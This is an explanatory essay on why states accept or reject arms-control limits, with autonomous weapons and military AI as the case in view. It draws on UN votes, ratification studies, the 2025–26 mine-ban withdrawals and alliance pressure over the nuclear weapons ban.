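# What predicts whether states accept limits on autonomous weapons and military AI

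## Treaties, votes and declarations: what it means for a state to accept a limit

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed limits on them at the United Nations since 2013, but no treaty yet deals with them specifically. Political scientists have studied why some states join treaties that restrict weapons and others stay out, mostly with evidence from landmines, cluster munitions, small arms and nuclear weapons. Their findings are a basis for judging which states would accept limits on autonomous weapons, or on military uses of artificial intelligence more widely.

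Whether a state has accepted a limit depends on what counts as accepting. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Three weeks later, a conference in Geneva ended without opening treaty negotiations because the United States, Russia and other military powers opposed them, the legal news service Jurist reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Governments need not have changed their minds, because a vote in New York and a negotiating mandate in Geneva involve different amounts of commitment, and the two bodies decide by different rules.

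### The weapons and the wider category

Israel's Harpy is clearly an autonomous weapon. This small unmanned aircraft circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives onto a radar when it finds one, with no operator choosing the target. The Phalanx gun on warships and Israel's Iron Dome air defence system are harder to classify. They can also fire at incoming missiles or shells without a human pressing a button, because there may be no time for a human to act. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, called such systems automatic because they repeat preprogrammed actions against objects in fairly controlled surroundings, and thought a treaty might reasonably exempt them. He conceded that the distinction is artificial, because autonomy comes in degrees.

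How autonomous weapons are defined matters to a government that already owns a Phalanx. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems (the UN's name for them), according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text settled some of the vocabulary but did not settle any rules. Sauer wrote in 2016 that only precursors and demonstrators existed, presumably counting the Harpy as a precursor. Ten years later, The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* described countries as already developing and using weapons that can select targets and use force against them without human intervention.

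A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a human, who makes the decision. The US military's Maven Smart System, for example, marks possible targets in satellite and drone images for an operator to accept or reject. Military AI, the broadest term, covers any use of AI by armed forces, including software that predicts when an aircraft engine will need repair. The Geneva talks concern autonomous weapons, so a treaty resulting from them might not cover decision support or logistics.

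### From a vote to compliance

Voting for a General Assembly resolution is one of the least demanding steps a government can take. Such resolutions are recommendations, so a yes vote creates no legal duty and needs no parliamentary approval. At most, it irritates an allied government. Endorsing a declaration is a slightly greater commitment, because critics can later cite the standards of conduct that the government endorsed. States that endorse the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, from 2023, are open to this kind of criticism, but no court or treaty body can hold them to it.

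Backing negotiations means supporting a process meant to end in a binding instrument, an agreement that creates legal duties for the states that join it. Fewer states have done this than voted for the resolution, which received 163 votes in favour. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 130 countries had signalled support for a new treaty by October 2026. At the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it, a figure Jurist repeated. By early September, just over 70 had accepted the draft text then under discussion as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

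The decline in support is probably less steep than those figures make it look. The Geneva forum has 128 members and the UN has 193. If all 98 supporters are members of the forum, they make up about 77 per cent of it, not far below the 84 per cent of UN members that voted for the resolution. The counts below 163 also come from people who want a treaty, and "open to" is a generous category. Automated Decision Research is the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, and Løvold writes for a newsletter published by the advocacy group Lex International.

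Signing a treaty announces an intention to join it and creates little obligation beyond a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. *Joining the Mine Ban Convention*, from the UN's disarmament office, describes the later steps for the landmine ban, which 133 states signed. To become a party, a signatory has to ratify, which generally requires action by the national parliament and then the deposit of a formal document with the UN Secretary-General. The treaty takes effect for that state on the first day of the sixth month after the deposit. A state that never signed can accede instead, with the same legal result. The convention allows no reservations, so a government cannot join and keep an exception for one border or one type of mine.

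A state can sign a treaty and still not have ratified it more than two decades later. The Marshall Islands signed the Ottawa Convention before it closed for signature in March 1999 and had not ratified it by August 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Convention*.

Most of a treaty's military and financial burden comes from complying with it. Parties to the mine ban must destroy their stockpiles within four years, clear mined land within ten (with extensions on request) and report every year. But a government can do much of this without joining a treaty. The United States never signed the mine ban, yet in 2014 the Obama administration banned the production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines and limited their use to the Korean peninsula. The Trump administration allowed their production and deployment anywhere in 2020, and two years later the Biden administration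 essentially restored the 2014 policy, as the Arms Control Association recounts. Each president could reverse the previous one's policy without breaking a treaty. A state that ratifies gives up that freedom, or at least makes it harder to use.

States may take one of these steps and refuse the next partly because different people make each decision. Diplomats cast votes at the UN, while ratification also involves the defence ministry, the parliament and sometimes an ally. A resolution that calls for progress is also easier to support than a draft treaty with prohibitions, because each government can imagine the resolution leading to a treaty it would accept. Some states also risk little by supporting a measure because they expect others to block it. This motive is hard to observe, but it would make early support a poor guide to later ratification.

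The strength of the rule matters as well as the form of the commitment. The United States rejected the mine ban but is a party to a 1996 protocol that restricts anti-personnel mines without banning them. So a government can ratify a weak rule while refusing even to open talks on a strong one. Single words mattered at the November 2026 conference, where Russia objected to "negotiate" but accepted "elaborate", according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

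### The treaties that supply the evidence

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980, or CCW, is the forum in Geneva where states discuss autonomous weapons. It is a framework with five protocols, each on one category of weapon, and a protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth. One of the five banned blinding lasers preventively. The convention has 128 parties, according to the Associated Press article *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). It is attractive as a venue because the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong, though Iran and North Korea do not.

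The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty (Ottawa Convention) prohibits the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Canada and other governments negotiated it outside the CCW because they thought the CCW's rules on mines were too weak. The treaty had 164 parties in 2022 and has about 160 now, after Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left in the winter of 2025–26. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined.

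States also negotiated the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions outside the CCW. It bans weapons that scatter many small explosives over an area. About 110 states are parties, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine have not joined, and Lithuania withdrew in 2025. The CCW's talks on cluster munitions ended in 2011 without agreement.

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires exporting states to assess whether the arms they sell, from rifles to warships, would contribute to serious violations of international law, and to refuse the sale if the risk is too high. It does not ban any weapon. More than 110 states belong, including China since 2020. Russia and India have not joined. The United States signed in 2013 but never ratified the treaty, and announced in 2019 that it did not intend to.

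The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans nuclear weapons for every member. It has more than 70 parties, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states or the members of NATO has joined.

### Consensus in Geneva, majority in New York

The CCW decides by consensus, which in practice means that a proposal passes only if no participating state objects. Any one of the 128 parties can therefore block an agreement, as the Associated Press pointed out, and agreements that pass tend to be close to the position of the least willing states. Many governments that dislike a text stay silent and let it through.

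The UN General Assembly adopts disarmament resolutions by majority vote, so a handful of states cannot block them. The resolutions go first to the First Committee, where every UN member has a vote, and then to the full Assembly. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text of the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week, on 2 April, by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

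The Assembly can adopt a treaty by majority vote, but it cannot make any state join, and the three states that objected in 2013 have still not done so. The voting rule determines whether there is a treaty to join and how strong it is. States that expect to stay out have less reason to care about how strong the treaty is than about whether it exists.

Consensus also makes states' positions harder to study, because a meeting that decides without a vote leaves no roll call. When a proposal fails in Geneva, the official record may show who spoke against it, but it may not show which states opposed it silently and let others object. Systematic evidence on states' positions on autonomous weapons therefore comes largely from votes in New York and tallies of public statements.

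### How researchers measure acceptance

The most demanding of the usual measures is the time a state takes to ratify. Karlas (2023), in *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons*, used it to study the CCW, the mine ban and the cluster munitions convention. The method, survival analysis, follows each state from when it could first join until it joins or the study ends. A state that has not joined by the end is recorded as having stayed out for at least that long. This improves on a simple list of members and non-members, which would treat a state that ratified in the first year like one that took twenty.

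Such studies usually report their results as hazard ratios. As an invented example, suppose 100 secure states and 100 threatened states are outside a treaty on 1 January, and 10 of the secure states and 5 of the threatened ones join during the year. The hazard, which is the chance that a state still outside the treaty joins that year, is 10 per cent for the secure group and 5 per cent for the threatened group. The hazard ratio for being threatened is 5 divided by 10, or 0.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that threat makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 would mean that threatened states join at twice the rate of secure ones.

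The ratio compares yearly rates, not final membership. If the rates in the example stay constant for ten years, the share of secure states that have joined is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65 per cent, and the share of threatened states is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 40 per cent. After thirty years the shares are 96 and 79 per cent. The hazard ratio stays at 0.5 throughout, while the gap in membership grows and then shrinks. A factor with a large effect on delay may therefore have only a modest effect on which states eventually join. Real studies also hold other differences between states constant when estimating the ratio, so the result depends on which differences they include.

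Ratification dates have weaknesses that no statistical method removes. A state may ratify late because its foreign ministry is small and its parliament is busy, or because its government is reluctant, and the data can look the same in both cases. The date also doesn't show whether the state complies. States may join mainly the treaties they would have obeyed anyway, in which case a long list of members reflects little change in behaviour. There is no treaty on autonomous weapons to ratify, so researchers can only use ratification dates from treaties on other weapons.

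UN votes on autonomous weapons cover nearly every state and several years. But states give up little by casting them, and the results are sensitive to a resolution's wording. On 6 November 2025 the First Committee approved two resolutions on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The general resolution drew 5 abstentions, and the one on AI in nuclear command and control drew 44.

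Attendance also affects the totals. That same day the committee approved the yearly resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly passed it on 1 December by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions, according to the UN record *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Most or all of the eight additional yes votes could have come from delegations that were absent in November, since the number of states voting rose from 169 to 177.

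Surveys of officials come closer to the reasons behind a state's position than votes or ratification dates do, because they allow experiments. A researcher can describe a hypothetical treaty to diplomats or military officers, change one feature, such as whether a rival has joined or whether inspectors would check compliance, and see whether support changes. But samples are small, officials in closed governments seldom answer, and respondents may repeat the official line. Officials who personally favour a treaty may also not be the ones who decide.

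### Four explanations

Political scientists have offered four main explanations for why some states join treaties and others stay out. On the security view, states that face military threats avoid giving up weapons they might need. On the alliance view, states that rely on a stronger power for protection follow that power's position. On the producer view, states that make a weapon, or are close to making it, resist limits on it because they would lose the most. On the advocacy view, governments join because of campaigns, democratic government and the example of neighbouring states. These explanations can all be true at once, and some studies combine them. Karlas, for example, argues that an insecure environment impedes or delays ratification, that democracies and states in regions with many members are more likely to ratify, and that how much security a state would give up under a particular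 treaty can change how much each of these factors matters.

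## The security view: threatened states keep their options open

Scholars have attributed opposition to arms control to security threats more often than to anything else, during the Cold War and since. They reason that because no world government protects states from their neighbours or makes those neighbours keep their promises, each state has to defend itself.

### The security dilemma and Gray's paradox

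In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis described how the security dilemma can drive even peaceful states to arm against each other. Suppose two neighbours want only to be safe, and one buys artillery to protect its border. The other cannot tell whether the guns are for defence or attack, so it buys its own, which gives the first a reason to buy more. Both have spent money without becoming safer. A treaty would leave both better off, but a state that disarms while its neighbour secretly keeps its guns is worse off than with no treaty.

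Jervis thought agreement was still possible, and more likely when defence has the advantage over attack and governments can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. His reasoning doesn't easily explain a ban on landmines. Mines mostly protect ground that an army already holds, so by his reasoning a nervous but peaceful state would want to keep them.

The strategist Colin Gray took a harder line in 1992, arguing that threatened states reject arms control whatever the balance between attack and defence, and that limits on weapons matter only for those states. He concluded that arms control is possible only when nobody needs it, and called this the arms control paradox. *External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control* (Risse, 2022) reviews the cases that scholars usually cite for this view. For example, Israel stays outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because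 it wants a deterrent, and North Korea cited the American threat when it left the treaty in 2003. Such cases are weak evidence, because an analyst can nearly always find a threat behind a refusal. A fair test needs a measure of threat that does not depend on how the state behaved towards the treaty.

Charles Glaser, who shares many of Gray's assumptions about how states behave, argued in 1994 that a threatened state can also gain from arms control, because the limits apply to its rival too. Roughly, joining a treaty benefits a state if *b* + *p* × *h* is greater than *v*, where *v* is the weapon's value to the state's own defence, *h* is the harm it expects if its rival has the weapon, *p* is how much joining raises the chance that the rival gives the weapon up, and *b* is any other gain, such as fewer civilian casualties or goodwill abroad. A threat raises *v*, as Jervis and Gray say, but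 it also raises *h*. The two increases may roughly offset each other if *p* is close to 1. If *p* is close to 0, the increase in *h* has little effect, so the threat makes joining less attractive.

Greece and Turkey, which are old rivals, come close to the favourable case. Both deposited their documents for joining the mine ban on 25 September 2003, according to the United Nations' official register of the treaty's parties, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, so neither had to join first. A state has no prospect of joining alongside its rival if that rival will stay out regardless.

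### Threat and the speed of ratification

Karlas set out to explain why some states joined treaties against inhumane weapons and others did not. Most research on these treaties instead explains where they came from, and credits campaigners and sympathetic governments. Karlas points out that every state was exposed to the same campaigns, so the campaigns alone cannot explain why states responded differently.

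Karlas argues that insecurity slows a state's ratification of weapons treaties, while democracy and having many treaty members in its region speed it up. He tested this on ratification dates for the CCW, the mine ban and the cluster munition ban. He counts more than fighting as insecurity, since a state can live beside a dangerous neighbour for decades, rarely enter an armed dispute, and still rely on mines or cluster munitions for its defence.

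A treaty's demands also matter. The mine ban obliges a state to destroy a weapon it may rely on, whereas much of the CCW only restricts how armies use weapons. Karlas argues that the effect of a threat depends on how much security a treaty requires a state to give up. If so, a threatened government should hesitate longer over joining the mine ban than the CCW. India and Israel fit this expectation, since both have joined the CCW but not the mine ban.

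Other work on ratification mostly agrees. *Multilateral arms control*, a conference paper by Karlas, covers eight universal treaties and 205 states from 1963 to 2018. Karlas again found that democracy and the behaviour of a state's peers favour ratification, and that external threats and possession of the weapon also affect it, by changing how much security a state would give up by ratifying. *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (Onderco and Vignoli, 2025) covers 1976 to 2020 and finds that rivalry between states, its measure of threat, slowed ratification.

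Onderco and Vignoli also found that states are slower to join treaties that impose strong obligations, and faster to join treaties that are precise or that delegate tasks to outside bodies. The delegation result is consistent with Jervis's argument. If an outside body checks compliance or settles disputes, a rival finds it harder to cheat, and a nervous government has less to fear from joining.

The pattern is much weaker for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. *Explaining state participation in ten universal WMD treaties* (2023), a survival analysis covering 1960 to 2022, found that security threats only weakly and incompletely explain who ratifies. States that possessed or pursued such weapons ratified later, and states were more likely to join when the ratification rate in their region was high. One plausible reason for the difference is that most threatened states could never have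 built a nuclear weapon and so gave up little by renouncing it, whereas mines are cheap and many armies have owned them.

### Threat and votes at the UN

Risse used General Assembly votes to measure what governments favour, because ratification also depends on parliaments and on pressure from other states. He and an assistant read 1,178 resolutions on arms control that the Assembly adopted between 1994 and 2017, and judged whether each strengthened or weakened arms control. A vote for a resolution that strengthens it scores 1, an abstention 0.5 and a vote against 0. The scores are reversed for the few resolutions that clearly weaken it. Mixed resolutions had their own scoring rules, and Risse dropped those that were mainly about something else.

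The average score was 0.939, because the Assembly adopts most of these resolutions by large majorities or without a vote. Japan had the highest average, at 0.980, and the United States the lowest, at 0.808. So the differences Risse was trying to explain were mostly small.

Risse's main measure of threat was rivalry, a hostile relationship in which war is possible and both states prepare for it. Across 135,868 votes by 169 countries, states with a rival voted almost exactly like states without one. The estimated difference was −0.0009, which chance could easily produce. To check whether the data were too thin to reveal a real effect, Risse set −0.005 as the smallest effect that would matter, equivalent to shifting one step (such as from yes to abstention) on one resolution in a hundred. The 90 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from −0.004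 to 0.002, which excludes an effect that large. Armed disputes between states also made no detectable difference.

The estimate of zero for the relationship between threats and support for arms control counts against Gray, who expected threatened states always to oppose it. The estimate less clearly supports Glaser. *External threats and state support for arms control* (Risse 2024), the published version of this part of the work, leaves open two explanations that would both produce an estimate of zero. Either threats have nothing to do with support for arms control, or they increase its disadvantages and benefits by similar amounts, which cancel out.

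The result was clearer when rivals were separated by power. Risse counted seven major powers: China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. He argued that such states can shape or block agreements, so a weaker rival would give up weapons while the major power kept its own, which makes *p* low in the formula. As this reasoning implies, lesser powers with a major-power rival scored lower, by 0.010. Major powers with a major-power rival showed no significant difference.

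A drop of 0.010 amounts to one step down on about two resolutions in a hundred. In the same model, owning nuclear weapons was associated with a drop of 0.069, nearly seven times as large. Risse illustrates the finding with Iran and North Korea, which opposed the Arms Trade Treaty. Both have disputes with the United States that go well beyond the military balance, so they might also reject an agreement because the United States had shaped it.

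### States at war with rebels

Most wars since the Cold War have been civil wars, and for these Risse found the opposite of what Gray's argument suggests. Governments in a civil war scored 0.008 higher than others on resolutions about conventional weapons, equivalent to a more favourable vote on roughly three of the 193 resolutions. The difference disappeared in votes on other kinds of weapon, which makes sense because rebels fight with rifles and mines. In the Middle East, however, states became less supportive when they were in a civil war.

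Risse argues that governments fighting rebels may support limits on conventional arms, even though they want weapons themselves, because limits can reduce the flow of weapons to rebels and make a war shorter and less destructive. To see whether governments reason this way, he read 446 General Assembly speeches on conventional arms control by states in civil wars. These states announced support for some measure in 389 speeches and opposition in 175, sometimes in the same speech. They brought up their own war in 122 speeches, mentioning benefits of arms control in 116 of those and drawbacks in 29.

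Sudan cited terrorists' use of landmines as a reason to support the mine ban. Sri Lanka complained in 1996 that a moratorium on mine exports had "cut off the supplies to Government forces". Colombia insisted on its right to buy arms for self-defence but still backed the Arms Trade Treaty.

The speeches show how governments justify their positions more reliably than they show what motivated them. Risse did not compare them with speeches by states at peace, which may praise arms control just as often. Eight of the 35 countries with civil wars never spoke on the subject during those wars, and India alone gave 73 of the speeches. Still, the votes and speeches together make it hard to argue that danger in itself turns governments against limits. Rebels pose a different threat from a neighbouring army, and a ban on small or crude weapons may hurt the rebels as well as the government.

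### Why ratification and voting give different answers

Karlas concluded that insecurity delays ratification, while Risse found no overall effect of rivalry on support. Both can be right, because Karlas studied legal commitments and broadly defined insecurity, whereas Risse studied votes and rivalries or disputes with particular states.

Onderco and Vignoli measured threat by rivalry, as Risse did, and the outcome by ratification, as Karlas did, and their result resembled Karlas's. This suggests that Risse and Karlas disagree mainly because Risse studied voting and Karlas studied ratification. Even a badly threatened state can vote for a resolution and keep its mines, but it has to destroy them if it ratifies the mine ban.

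The mix of weapons studied probably contributes to the gap too. More than a third of Risse's resolutions concerned nuclear weapons, and threat is a poor predictor of ratification for treaties on weapons of mass destruction as well. Only about a sixth concerned conventional weapons, and the average score on those was 0.984, which leaves very little disagreement for threat to explain. The studies also cover different years and control for different variables, so nobody can say exactly how much of the gap each factor explains.

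UN votes on autonomous weapons are therefore likely to understate how much security threats affect states' willingness to accept limits. Some governments that vote yes face such threats, and the research on ratification suggests that they would join a treaty more slowly than others, if at all.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Survival analysis normally stops following a state once it has joined, so these studies say little about members that change their minds. In 2025 several did. Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munition ban took effect on 6 March, the first time any state had left a humanitarian arms treaty, according to SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons*. Five withdrawals from the mine ban followed, with these dates in the United Nations register:

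| State | Ratified or acceded | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 12 May 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 12 May 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 1 July 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 9 January 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 27 December 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Exits are a good test of the security view because each state can be compared with its own past. All five states were European democracies when they joined and when they left. The largest relevant change was Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and all five border Russia.

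The departing states had also been slow to join. Norway, Germany and the United Kingdom ratified in 1998, but Poland, which signed in 1997, took 15 years to ratify. Lithuania declared on signing that it would ratify once the relevant conditions were met. Two Pacific island states joined while the others were preparing to leave. The Marshall Islands, which had signed in 1997, joined in March 2025, and Tonga joined on 25 June, two days before the Baltic states gave notice.

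The reasons states gave for leaving the landmine treaty closely match the security view. Liang's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (2025) reported that the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal on 18 March 2025, citing the threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus. According to The Brussels Times' *Estonia and Lithuania withdraw from landmine treaty* (2025), Lithuania regards "Putin's Russia as the greatest long-term existential threat to Europe" and wanted every available means of defence. Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted* reported that Finnish officials also pointed to growing threats.

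Poland told the other parties that "effective disarmament cannot be one-sided". It argued that it could not restrain its own forces while Russia was building up its military and using mines in Ukraine. Glaser's argument does not apply here. Russia never joined the mine ban, so Poland's membership did not stop Russia from having mines, and the war made mines more valuable to Poland.

But governments that leave a treaty have an incentive to cite a threat, whatever their other motives. Human Rights Watch argued in an article on ReliefWeb that the withdrawals were meant more to show resolve than to add a new option for defence, and that mines might harm a country's own citizens more than an invader. The preparations since then suggest that showing resolve was not the only motive. Finland planned to start training conscripts to use mines in 2026. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that Poland would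 be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours if a threat emerged, according to Reuters' *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* (2026).

Threat alone explains the timing less well. All five governments gave notice within two months, more than three years after the invasion. Each may have found it easier to leave because the others were leaving too. If so, regional example encouraged states to leave a treaty rather than join one.

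Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) argued that the withdrawals put civilians at unnecessary risk. A group of 101 Nobel laureates appealed in defence of the treaty, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the governments to reconsider. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* recounts that many other parties to the treaty called on the five to reverse their decisions. None did so before its withdrawal took effect, and none needed the other members' permission to leave.

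### Ukraine could not leave

Under Article 20 of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, a withdrawal takes effect six months after notice. If the state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it has to wait until the conflict is over. The rule keeps members from dropping the ban when they are most tempted to use mines, but it also gives a state that fears an attack a reason to withdraw well before a war starts.

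Ukraine ratified the Ottawa Convention in 2005. When it signed, it had the world's fifth-largest arsenal of anti-personnel mines, according to Babel's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention*. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty until Russia's aggression completely stopped, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. Of the 334 members of parliament present, 299 voted in favour and none against, according to the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention*.

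Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025) quotes the ministry as saying that Russia's mass use of mines had given the aggressor an advantage. The ministry argued that nobody could have foreseen such circumstances when Ukraine joined the convention, and that the ban now restricted Ukraine's right to self-defence. In its notice to the UN, Ukraine relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances. Human Rights Watch replied in *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) that Article 62 does not apply to armed conflict.

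Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the parties that formally objected. In December 2025 the annual meeting of the parties concluded that the treaty does not allow suspension and that Ukraine remains bound by it. The other members were firmer with Ukraine, which was under invasion, than they could be with five countries at peace, including Poland, because Article 20 gave them legal grounds only against Ukraine.

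### The neighbours that stayed

Fourteen countries share a land border with Russia. Five have left the mine ban, and six never joined it: Azerbaijan, China, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Mongolia and North Korea. Only Belarus, Norway and Ukraine are still parties, compared with about 87 per cent of states that do not border Russia. A border with Russia is a crude measure of threat, however. Fear of a Russian invasion is not why China and North Korea stay outside the ban, and Belarus is Russia's ally.

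Ukraine is a member against its will, so Norway is the only neighbour of Russia that has reason to fear it and has chosen to stay. Reuters noted this exception in February 2026. Norway also formally objected to Ukraine's suspension. Sweden, Romania and Moldova, which are close to Russia or the war but do not border Russia, also stayed.

A threat is not enough to make a state leave. Mines may be worth less to Norway than to Finland or Poland, because its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, far from most Norwegians. Norway also has more invested in the treaty than the five states that left. It was among the first to ratify, and governments concluded the text in Oslo in September 1997. Either difference could explain Norway's decision to stay, but one case is not enough to separate their effects.

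## The alliance view: states follow the country that protects them

Norway has stayed in the mine ban although the United States, its most powerful ally, never joined. It once looked ready to take a similar course on nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2017) recounts in Good Authority that a Labour-led government gave significant funding to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), and that in 2013 Norway hosted the first of three conferences on the humanitarian effects of these weapons. But Norway stayed away from the 2017 negotiations on the nuclear weapons ban. Labour had lost the 2013 election, which may explain part of the change, but it returned to power in 2021 and Norway still has not joined the nuclear ban.

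The alliance view has to explain why Norway followed Washington on nuclear weapons and not on mines.

### Fear, joint operations and pressure

A protected state may fear that its protector will leave it to fight alone. If this fear drives its policy, it should adopt the protector's position without being asked, even on weapons that its own forces never handle. The most dependent states should be the most loyal, and a state that comes to need less protection should feel freer to join a treaty.

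Joint operations create a more practical difficulty. Treaties that ban a weapon usually also forbid members to help anyone else use it. An officer from a member state might serve in a headquarters where an American commander orders a strike with the banned weapon, or refuel the aircraft that carries it. If this difficulty is what keeps states from accepting a ban, we would expect their officials to object to particular clauses, and to stop objecting once the text protects soldiers who serve alongside non-members.

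The protector may also pressure its allies. The best evidence of this would be a case in which a government favoured a treaty, received a demand or a threat, and then changed its position. A letter to a government that already opposed the treaty is weak evidence that pressure determined its position.

Allies may also agree with their protector without being influenced by it. Poland and the United States are allies partly because both see Russia as a danger, and Poland might reject the same treaties if it had no allies. Comparing allies with non-allies is therefore less informative than studying states whose alliances changed, or allies of the same power that behaved differently.

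### Allies and the nuclear weapons ban

A nuclear umbrella is a nuclear-armed state's promise to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026*, from Norwegian People's Aid, counts 33 states under one. The United States protects 32 of them: Australia, Japan, South Korea and the 29 NATO members that have no nuclear weapons of their own. Russia protects the other, Belarus.

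None of the 33 states that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons had signed or ratified the nuclear weapons ban by the end of 2025, compared with 99 (64 per cent) of the 155 states that rely on neither their own nuclear weapons nor an ally's. In the General Assembly that year, all of the 33 except Australia and Belarus voted against the yearly resolution that urges states to join the treaty. The number of states that had signed or ratified it had reached 101 when its first Review Conference opened in New York at the end of November 2026, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026), and the US umbrella states did not attend.

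The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part in the 2017 negotiations on the nuclear weapon ban treaty. Chatham House (2021), the London think tank, traces this partly to an April 2016 motion in the Dutch parliament that urged the government to participate. The Dutch delegation still called for a vote at the end of the conference and was the only one to vote against the treaty, which passed by 122 to 1 with Singapore abstaining. The Dutch argued that the treaty conflicted with their obligations to NATO, lacked adequate verification provisions and undermined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

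### How the United States lobbied

On 17 October 2016, ten days before a First Committee vote on whether to start negotiations, the United States sent its NATO allies an informal paper. ICAN (2016), which received a leaked copy, reported that Washington urged them to vote no and "not to merely abstain", and to stay out of the negotiations if they began anyway.

*NATO Shores Up Hegemonial Power Through Nuke Deterrence* (Hall, 2016) quotes the US paper at length. The United States argued that at least nine of the elements proposed for a nuclear weapons ban would directly affect its ability to protect allies in Europe and Asia, and the allies' ability to fight alongside it. For instance, the US Navy could no longer refuse to confirm or deny that a ship carried nuclear weapons. An ally that signed might also feel legally bound to block all nuclear cooperation in NATO. The paper shows all three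 mechanisms, because its arguments concern joint operations and the protection itself, and the paper was also a form of pressure.

The committee voted 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to begin negotiations. Every NATO member voted no except the Netherlands, which abstained. Gibbons concluded that the pressure had worked, and it probably did for some governments, but many allies already opposed negotiations. In August 2016, two months before the letter, 22 states, most of them NATO members, had voted against a UN working group's report that recommended negotiations. The Netherlands went against both American requests, first by abstaining and then by taking part in the negotiations.

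Pressure is easier to see among states outside NATO, some of which had been more sympathetic. Hall, a campaigner with ICAN in Germany, watched the Afghan delegate leave the room just before the vote and return for other resolutions. At least seven states that voted on everything else that day missed this vote. Some states hoping to join NATO admitted privately that they did not want to endanger their applications. Hall had a stake in the outcome, but anyone can check the absences against the voting record.

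Sweden comes closest to the ideal case. It voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017. According to Gibbons, Defense News reported that September that US Defense Secretary Jim Mattis had warned Sweden in a letter that joining would put future military cooperation at risk. Sweden decided in 2019 not to sign, but a Swedish government inquiry had also advised against signing, so the letter may not have been decisive. Sweden went from criticizing the treaty and abstaining to voting against it at the UN after Russia invaded Ukraine, which both increased Sweden's fear and led it to join NATO in 2024.

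### Alliance, region and regime type

In *Why do states commit to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons?*, Mathy (2023) compared all 197 states that could join the treaty. The study looked for combinations of conditions that reliably go with joining or staying out, and separately ran a regression on the 68 states that had ratified and the 129 that had not.

States that had nuclear weapons or were under a nuclear umbrella were much less likely to ratify the nuclear weapons ban. Of these 44 states, only Kazakhstan had ratified. States were more likely to ratify if many of their regional partners had signed early, or if they already belonged to a nuclear-weapon-free zone, a regional treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out. Of the 83 states that had early-signing partners, belonged to such a zone and did not rely on nuclear weapons, 70 signed or ratified. Mathy concluded that security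 concerns outweigh regional pressure when the two conflict. Australia, for example, belongs to the South Pacific zone, and 11 of the 16 states in Oceania are parties to the ban, but Australia has not signed.

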